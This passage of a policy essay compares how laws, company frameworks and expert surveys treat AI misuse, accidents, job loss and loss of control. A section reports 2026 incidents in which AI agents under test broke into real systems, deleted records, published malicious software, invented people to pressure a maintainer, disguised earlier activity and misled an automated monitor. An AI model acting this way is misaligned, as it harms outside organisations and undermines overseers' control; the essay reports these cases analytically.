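The state laws mostly don't cover accidents either. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent running a power grid. Suppose it overloads a line and the blackout kills 60 people. That is enough deaths to meet the laws' threshold, but the laws probably wouldn't treat the risk as catastrophic, because the agent didn't help with a weapon, attack a computer system, commit one of the listed crimes or evade anyone's control.

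More surprisingly, the laws cover loss of control only narrowly. In California, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The test break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not meet either condition. An earlier version of the bill might have covered them. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. A legislature concerned mainly with AI takeover would be unlikely to have made that change.

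The European rules are broader. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates what people use AI for. Its "high-risk" uses include analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications, as Euronews (2025) reported, and it also covers AI built into products. Companies with the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can meet by following the voluntary code of practice. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code and a statement from its drafting chairs, who assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these duties.

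Those companies must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. All but loss of control are mainly misuse risks. Companies must also look for other risks to health, safety, rights and society, and the code gives major accidents, economic security and discrimination as examples to consider. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide in advance how much risk they will accept. A company could therefore conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to employment and do nothing more about it.

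The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents give accidents more weight. European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets these limits, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
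| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company would have to report the lethal blackout within ten days at the latest, and the test break-ins probably within five. The shortest deadline applies to damaged infrastructure, whether the cause was an attack, an error or a model out of control.

Of these instruments, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is mainly about takeover. The summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill, which is still only a proposal, would pause advanced AI development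 until a new federal agency had rules in place, and people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

### What triggers action inside the companies

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds. When tests suggest that a model has reached one, the company has to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back.

| Company | Thresholds for misuse | Thresholds related to loss of control |
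|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | AI that greatly speeds up AI research |
| OpenAI (framework of April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind (framework of September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation | AI that speeds up AI research, and reasoning that could help a model undermine human control |

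OpenAI has since added written safety arguments and a review before each wider use of a model, as it explained in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026).

None of these policies has a threshold for job loss or for ordinary accidents, such as wrong medical advice. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company, but Anthropic was worried about AI progress getting out of control, not about job loss.

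In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, a misuse risk, from its safety framework and left it to the company's usage rules. Five months later Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework. Both companies had heard the same warnings about takeover, so the warnings alone can't explain why they made opposite changes.

Companies don't always test for the risks they write down. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms examined reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Misuse and loss of control have written thresholds, but they may still get less attention than they need.

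### Who deals with accidents and jobs?

Institutions that predate AI often handle accidents involving it. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Since 2021, American road safety regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and aviation regulators certify aircraft systems before anyone flies with them. The EU AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in cars and aircraft to the laws that already cover those vehicles.

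People harmed by a faulty product can also sue. The EU's new product liability law counts software as a product and covers goods that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people cannot sue under the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, because only the state attorney general can enforce them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

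Chatbots that harm children did not fit well into any of the older systems, so legislators wrote new laws. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots as well as SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk. New York passed its own catastrophic risk law, the RAISE Act, that year and also enacted rules on chatbots and synthetic media (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Other states were considering bills on chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions, according to ZwillGen (2025). Passing laws on catastrophic risk did not stop California or New York from regulating other harms from AI.

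This division of work seems reasonable for accidents in medicine and transport. A regulator that knows how hospitals work can judge a diagnostic system better than an office that reads reports about bioweapons. The division is less reassuring when a general-purpose model does a job that no regulator approved it for, such as running part of a power grid.

The same defence is weaker for economic disruption. It is reasonable to leave job losses out of model safety rules, because a developer can't test a model for unemployment before releasing it and the remedies involve taxes, benefits and training. But other laws then need to deal with those losses. American unemployment insurance and rules on notice of mass layoffs apply whatever the cause, but neither was designed for a technology that might affect many occupations at once. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced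 a bill that would make large employers tell the government how many jobs they had cut because of AI. That would be only a first step, because the bill wouldn't prevent job losses or help the people affected.

### What lawmakers cut, and why

A gap in the rules doesn't by itself show crowding out, because it may have existed before anyone in government talked about takeover. Better evidence would be a government dropping a bill, postponing a duty or narrowing a mandate because a rule on loss of control had taken its place, and there are several possible examples.

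In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is the clearest case of a public body setting aside a present harm to concentrate on other risks. But the priorities the government listed were mostly forms of misuse, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute also kept working on loss of control. Critics who care most about bias have a legitimate grievance, but the change shifted attention mainly to security rather than to takeover.

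In the third draft of the European code, published in March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination from the list of compulsory risks to an optional one but kept loss of control compulsory. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* criticised the change. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology (CDT) Europe told Euronews (2025) that dealing with the most serious risks to fundamental rights would remain optional. A joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), objected that measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had also become voluntary. The final code kept the four compulsory risks.

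Discrimination, which was left off the Code of Practice's list of risks that companies must assess, is the risk most likely to have been displaced by fear of losing control. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about AI takeover, chaired one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter, so it's fair to ask whether the drafters' own worries shaped the list. But they also had a legal reason to leave discrimination out. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems discriminate too. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this reading of the Act too narrow, noting that the Act mentions bias and discrimination as examples.

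CDT may well be right about the law, but the drafters' reading would exclude discrimination whether or not loss of control was on the list, and nothing limited the list to four items. The human rights group WITNESS had a different explanation. Its policy manager welcomed the final code as more balanced than earlier drafts but said the drafters had put companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests (WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*).

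In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI. The rules for standalone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products moved to August 2028. The duties on the most advanced models, which took effect in August 2025, remained in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office also gained a larger enforcement role. This appears to fit what critics of takeover talk predicted, since rules on loss of control go ahead while people turned down for a loan by an unfair system wait longer for protection.

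The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies had also asked for a two-year pause. Missing standards and lobbying could be enough to explain the delay, even if fear of takeover played no part. The same law also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 December 2026 as the ban's starting date, about 16 months after the final version of the code, whose drafters had left this harm to voluntary measures.

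In February 2025 the European Commission said it would withdraw a proposed liability directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. This was a loss for victims of accidents and unfair decisions. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the directive, and no rule on AI takeover replaced it.

**California's bill on automated discipline and dismissal.** Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He objected that the bill was too broad and would burden businesses using harmless tools. He had made a similar complaint about burdens when he vetoed the stricter bill on catastrophic risk in 2024. The timing of the later veto fits the distraction argument better than his objection does.

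Rules on catastrophic risk have also been weakened before becoming law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as a milder successor to the bill that Newsom vetoed. New York's final law dropped the independent audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and reduced the fines. Illinois, however, adopted annual audits, starting in 2028, in a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

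In most of these cases, rules on loss of control and rules on other risks both grew weaker. That fits general resistance to regulation better than crowding out, which should have strengthened the rules on loss of control as the others weakened. Crowding out could still happen early in lawmaking, when a legislator's staff choose which bill to draft and leave no record of the bills they decided against. Interviewing those staff would be the best way to find out whether it does.

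In March 2026, Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the building of data centres until Congress passed a law on AI's dangers. That law would have to protect working families, privacy and civil rights as well as humanity's future, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. The summary of the superintelligence ban he proposed six months later doesn't mention jobs.

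A critic could call this crowding out within the office of a single senator, one known for defending workers. Coxon's resignation can't be the cause, because *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, is dated 3 September, five days before the resignation. Sanders also didn't have to give up the first bill to propose the second. A ban on systems that match people across a broad range of tasks would also block the kind of AI most likely to put many people out of work, so he may have thought the bill protected jobs without needing to mention them.

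## What harm has each kind of risk done so far?

In autumn 2025 Governor Newsom signed rules on catastrophic AI risk and vetoed rules on using software to fire workers. Whether those were the wrong priorities depends partly on how much harm each risk has done. Critics of takeover talk have a strong case when it comes to deaths. Automated systems have killed people on the roads and in the air, while nobody seems to have died because an AI system escaped human control. Other harms are harder to compare. Researchers can study accidents through court files and job losses through payroll data, but most public information about misuse and loss of control comes from the AI companies themselves.

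### Cyberattacks, fraud and war

The attack that Smith reported in November 2025 is the best-known case of AI misuse. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, though Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details that didn't work. The company's account describes how little human labour the attack took but doesn't quantify the damage.

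The harm is easier to see in ordinary crime. In August 2025 Anthropic said that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, with ransom demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 that Google says it stopped. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that four months later Google described an attacker, probably after money, whose AI agents compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. Stolen logins are mostly useful for later theft, so counting them doesn't measure anyone's loss.

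AI companies see misuse of their own products and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted, so it can't include those the company missed. Criminals who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers don't show up in any developer's logs.

AI's role is clear in at least one fraud case. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. It's usually harder to say how much harm AI added. Criminals impersonated bosses by email long before they could use deepfakes, so some of the money now lost to AI-assisted fraud would have been lost to ordinary fraud instead.

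The misuse with the most victims may be the creation of sexualised images, rather than hacking or fraud. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about 3 million such images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample, so the totals are rough. But even a tenth as many images would be a great deal of harm, and making them took no unusual skill.

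Military use is hard to classify. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* interviewed Israeli intelligence officers who said the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked each target independently. If the officers are right, this may be the deadliest use of AI so far. Whether people call it misuse or war will depend on whether they think the strikes were lawful, but strikes on people the system had marked in error would be accidents either way.

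### Could AI help a novice make a virus?

No one is publicly known to have hurt people with a biological weapon made using AI, so researchers have to test whether AI would help someone try. The largest public trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus that doctors use in gene therapy. Seventy-seven participants could use the web and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the web.

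Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the web group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. On one of those tasks, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the web group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates on that task were 80% and 63%, and the difference was statistically significant.

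This is only partly reassuring, because hardly anyone in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With nine successes in total, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6 times.

Hong and colleagues therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further before failing. For 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked, a larger share of that group reached the stage. So the models probably gave some help, but not enough to turn many novices into competent virologists within eight weeks.

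One reason may be that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. For one core task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't tell. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

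The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial, and AI companies have an interest in a reassuring answer. But Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The bigger problem is the result's age, because AI models have advanced a great deal since the summer of 2025. In its "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. No trial of comparable size seems to have tested novices using the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

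### Deaths and injuries from accidents

Road crashes provide some of the firmest evidence because police, insurers and regulators all investigate them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was watching a video. Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes but needs a driver who is paying attention. In April 2024 American road safety regulators said they had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot appeared to play a part. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a death in 2019 and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

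A count of crashes involving driverless cars doesn't show how many crashes the cars prevented. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared crashes in its cars' first 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel with the number expected from human drivers on similar roads. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo has a stake in the result, and serious crashes are rare enough to leave a wide margin of error. Still, driverless cars could be involved in more fatal accidents every year while saving lives overall.

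In medicine, proving that an AI system caused an injury is much harder. Reuters reported in February 2026 that American regulators had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries involving a navigation system for sinus surgery since its maker added AI to it in 2021, compared with eight in the years before. At least ten patients were harmed in the reported cases. The reports are unconfirmed, the company said there was no credible evidence that the AI was to blame, and surgeons may have been using the device more.

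AI may also have caused harm that is harder to notice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four centres in Poland who had started using AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found them in 22.4%. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the study didn't capture. But if relying on AI made the doctors less observant, some patients went home with growths that the doctors would previously have found, and had no reason to report an accident.

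The deadliest failures of automation in aviation and weapons didn't involve machine learning. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries mistook two friendly aircraft over Iraq for threats and killed three airmen. The number of deaths from AI in these fields is therefore in the hundreds if AI includes all automated decisions, but may be zero if it includes only systems that learn from data.

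Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. In "Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes..." (November 2026), the Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. So **no evidence ties the outages to an AI-run attack**, although hurried patching of flaws found by AI may have contributed to one of them.

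The most publicized claims concern chatbots and suicide, and they remain allegations. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son, and OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence ("Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI", Tech Policy Press, October 2026). More than a dozen private suits are also pending.

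A trial might establish what a chatbot told one person, but not whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. Some people in a group that large will die by suicide whatever the chatbot tells them, and others may be alive because it sent them to a helpline, though neither fact excuses a chatbot that encouraged someone to die by suicide.

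### Who has lost work?

Payroll records don't include the reason a job disappeared, so the strongest evidence that AI is responsible for some losses comes from comparing workers who are more and less exposed to it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest American payroll company. From late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The gap remained after the study controlled for anything that affected a whole firm at once, which makes a general slump at technology companies a less likely explanation.

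The Bank of Korea's figures show the same pattern, with losses among the young and gains among people in their fifties. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Lichtinger and Hosseini found a similar pattern in the records of 285,000 American firms. After firms adopted AI, their junior employment fell compared with other firms, mostly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. The people harmed are hard to find because a graduate who never gets an offer doesn't know that AI was the reason.

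Studies of whole workforces have found much less harm. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of jobs in America wasn't changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. It found that chatbots had no detectable effect on either, and it ruled out average effects above 1%.

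These findings don't necessarily conflict. Workers under 26 in exposed occupations are a small part of any labour force, so they could do badly without moving a national average. The Danish study also followed people who mostly had jobs already, whereas the American losses fell largely on people looking for one. Sceptics have a reasonable alternative explanation for the American losses. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just after technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and firms that need to shrink often begin with new recruits. Comparisons within firms weaken that explanation but don't rule it out. All four studies rely on data from 2025 or earlier, when AI could do far less than it can now.

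Many people expected call centres to lose jobs first. In "After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking" (October 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that worldwide employment in the industry was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Lower wages are also a form of economic disruption, but the unemployment rate doesn't measure them.

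The Philippines, which depends heavily on this work, has seen the opposite. Its industry association says that contact centres and business process firms, which handle other companies' office work, added about 60,000 workers in 2025 ("AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?", The Straits Times, November 2026). The association has an interest in reporting growth, and its figure covers more than call centres. Employers might well cut staff in expensive countries and move some of the remaining calls to Manila. If so, jobs in the Philippines could grow while the world total shrank, and that growth wouldn't show that the industry was safe.

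### Models that entered real systems

Before the summer of 2026, the evidence on loss of control came mostly from laboratory studies. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test they were taking. By the end of the month, Anthropic had also found three incidents. In August, ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported another from Meta. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* described what agents had done during tests there, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) covered three intrusions by Google's Gemini.

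| Developer or tester | Outcome | Its judgment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models entered Hugging Face's systems and, in the same incident, four accounts on other services | An "unprecedented cyber incident" |
| Anthropic | Four incidents, in one of which a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | First an operational failure, later misalignment |
| Meta | One model hacked another company | A misconfigured test, with an investigation under way |
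| Google | One model entered three companies' systems and stopped on realising that they were real | Its testing partner has changed its procedures |
| AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, with no real-world harm found | "Possible, sustained, and new" |

In July, Anthropic accepted its models' written reasoning that they were in a simulation, and concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake. By September, it had decided that the models had been reckless and had discounted strong evidence that the targets were real. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. An internal research model stopped when it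 realised that it was attacking a real system, but it usually carried on in reruns, which suggested that it had stopped by luck.

AISI ran one challenge 122 times across seven models, which allows a rough comparison between developers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted outside its instructions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, but a human reviewer refused. AISI admits that its own choices made such behaviour more likely, because it allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters and, in some runs, wrongly gave the agent the impression that the task had no legitimate solution. Some agents misbehaved even in runs without that error.

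The damage was small compared with that from accidents or ordinary cybercrime. Some organisations lost data and had to deal with intruders, but nobody reported an injury, and people regained control every time. These incidents would almost certainly count as "deviation", the mildest category on the scale that Stix and colleagues use.

Most of these models had been told to hack something, and Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. But the problem may not be confined to hacking tests. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, reported that over the summer OpenAI agents searching American government websites had gone beyond what people asked of them. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI's agents don't appear to have disclosed any nonpublic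 information. Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluation lab, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work in response to such problems. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. A second pause began in late September and ended on 1 October. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI paused this time because an agent got around internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot.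 Some news coverage instead connected the pause to the government websites, because OpenAI disclosed the two within hours of each other.

The pauses are evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the problem, because delays are expensive for a company in a race, but they don't add to the harm done. The August pause also isn't purely about loss of control, since a model that is very good at cyberattacks would be just as worrying if a criminal used it.

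### What incident counts miss

There were almost no reports of break-ins by AI models before July 2026. They then rose suddenly, partly because developers had started looking for them. Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents. That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth incident, which dated from January and became public in September. Google's three intrusions also happened before July, in May. Chan (2026) noted in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the first three organisations Claude entered hadn't noticed. They found out because Anthropic, unlike a criminal, had kept a log and told them.

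Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than a count of news stories because it puts some limit on what remains undiscovered. The search may still have missed incidents, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial filter had flagged, and Anthropic found in separate tests that Mythos 5's reasoning could lead an automated monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would also give a misleading rate, since the model had no chance to attack anyone in most of those transcripts.

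Counts also depend on what people call an incident. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, far more than anyone had disclosed. We can't tell whether that number is alarming without knowing how many of the incidents were trivial.

Another problem is that public databases mostly collect what journalists write about. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that builds entries from news articles. One entry, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025), concerns three security flaws that researchers discovered and Google fixed. Its AI-written summary mentions no victim, but in a simple tally the entry would count the same as a death. Stanford University's AI Index reported 233 incidents in another public database for 2024, 56% more than the year before.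 That rise could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more reporters covering the subject.

The omissions affect some of the four risks more than others. A deepfake or a runaway agent makes a news story with a date, a victim and a company to blame, but a growth that a doctor overlooks or a job that a firm never advertises does not. Ranking AI risks by incident counts would therefore understate economic disruption and less visible accidents, including some of the harms that critics say takeover talk pushes aside.

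### Harms that could happen only once

Even a perfect database would contain no AI takeovers, because none has happened in the four years since the release of ChatGPT. But if the chance of takeover had been 53% in each of those years, there would still have been a 5% probability of getting through all four, because 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 is about 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, then, four years without a takeover rule out only a constant yearly risk of more than about half. They are even weaker evidence about the next four years, because the systems of 2022 were far too weak to take over anything and later ones will be stronger.

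The record of harm is also subject to a selection effect. Only survivors can compile it, so it can never include human extinction, whether from an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic. The contrast critics draw between real and hypothetical harms therefore doesn't separate misuse from takeover. Misuse has a long record of fraud and theft but, like loss of control, has not yet caused the catastrophes people fear most.

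An empty record isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely, either. People who worry about one have to rely on experiments, arguments about how it might happen, and near misses. A near miss is informative when it shares a cause with the disaster. Engineers learn from a cracked wing that held, because the same crack could bring down the next aircraft. The break-ins of 2026 partly resemble takeover scenarios because capable models exceeded limits they were supposed to follow, and in AISI's tests one of them edited its earlier activity so that it looked harmless. But according to OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the models in these tests were trying to finish the task that people had given them. A takeover would need a system with the goal of keeping what it had gained, or a task that required it to do so.

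## How likely do experts think each risk is?

Any estimate of how likely an unprecedented catastrophe is has to rely on someone's judgement. The most detailed comparison of AI risks so far is a study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026. Its panel of 272 experts gave misaligned AI about a one-in-six chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, slightly less than AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. When another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible, because the panel estimated how likely each risk was, while the researchers named only their greatest worry.

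### How the panel worked

The study used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to pool expert opinion without holding a meeting. Experts answer questions separately and anonymously, then see how the others answered and why, and can revise their answers. Anonymity discourages people from deferring to the most eminent member of the group, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements caused by different readings of them. The method gives no way to tell whether people who move towards the average have learned something or just feel more comfortable there.

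The panelists first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. 214 people completed all three rounds. To qualify, they needed at least two years' work on AI risk or governance, or three substantial publications. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were in Europe or North America. Nine worked for leading AI companies.

The study, led by the research group MIT FutureTech, asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, under each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, so one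 expert may have imagined strict laws and another a voluntary code.

The table gives the panel's average probability of catastrophe for nine of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
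| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | above 11% | 11% |
| Unreliable systems | above 5% | 5–10% |

The first figure for misalignment is the sum of the 9% that remained after mitigation and the 8 points that mitigation took off. The figures of 17% for environmental harm and 7% for false information come from PPC Land, a marketing news site. Unreliable systems are the closest match to accidents. Their range under mitigation is inferred to be 5–10%, because all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and unreliable systems weren't among the five that stayed above 10%.

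The order of the risks at the top of the table means little because their 95% ranges overlap. The range for dangerous capabilities is 16.9% to 26.4%, for weapons and cyberattacks 15.1% to 27.5%, and for power centralization 12.1% to 24.8%. The estimate for misalignment falls inside all three. Different experts also rated each risk, because they judged severity only in fields they said they knew. About 125 panel members claimed expertise in misalignment, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 in environmental harm.

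With mitigation, misalignment drops below both environmental harm and unemployment, because its figure falls by nearly half while the figure for environmental harm falls by less than a third. One panellist thought that better methods for catching AI systems that hide their aims, along with slower progress, could prevent much of the danger. Others expected such measures to help only a little. The panel may have thought misalignment relatively easy to reduce, or the higher figures may have fallen more simply because they started higher. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't distinguish these explanations.

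### What counts as a catastrophe?

A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, a threat to humanity's existence, financial losses of more than $100 billion, a total surveillance state, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech told experts to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm by the most severe one, so a risk that might cost more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic even if it killed no one.

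If a million deaths were only as bad as losing $100 billion, a life would be worth $100,000. The US Department of Transportation values a life at more than $10 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, a million deaths would be over 100 times as bad as the smallest financial catastrophe.

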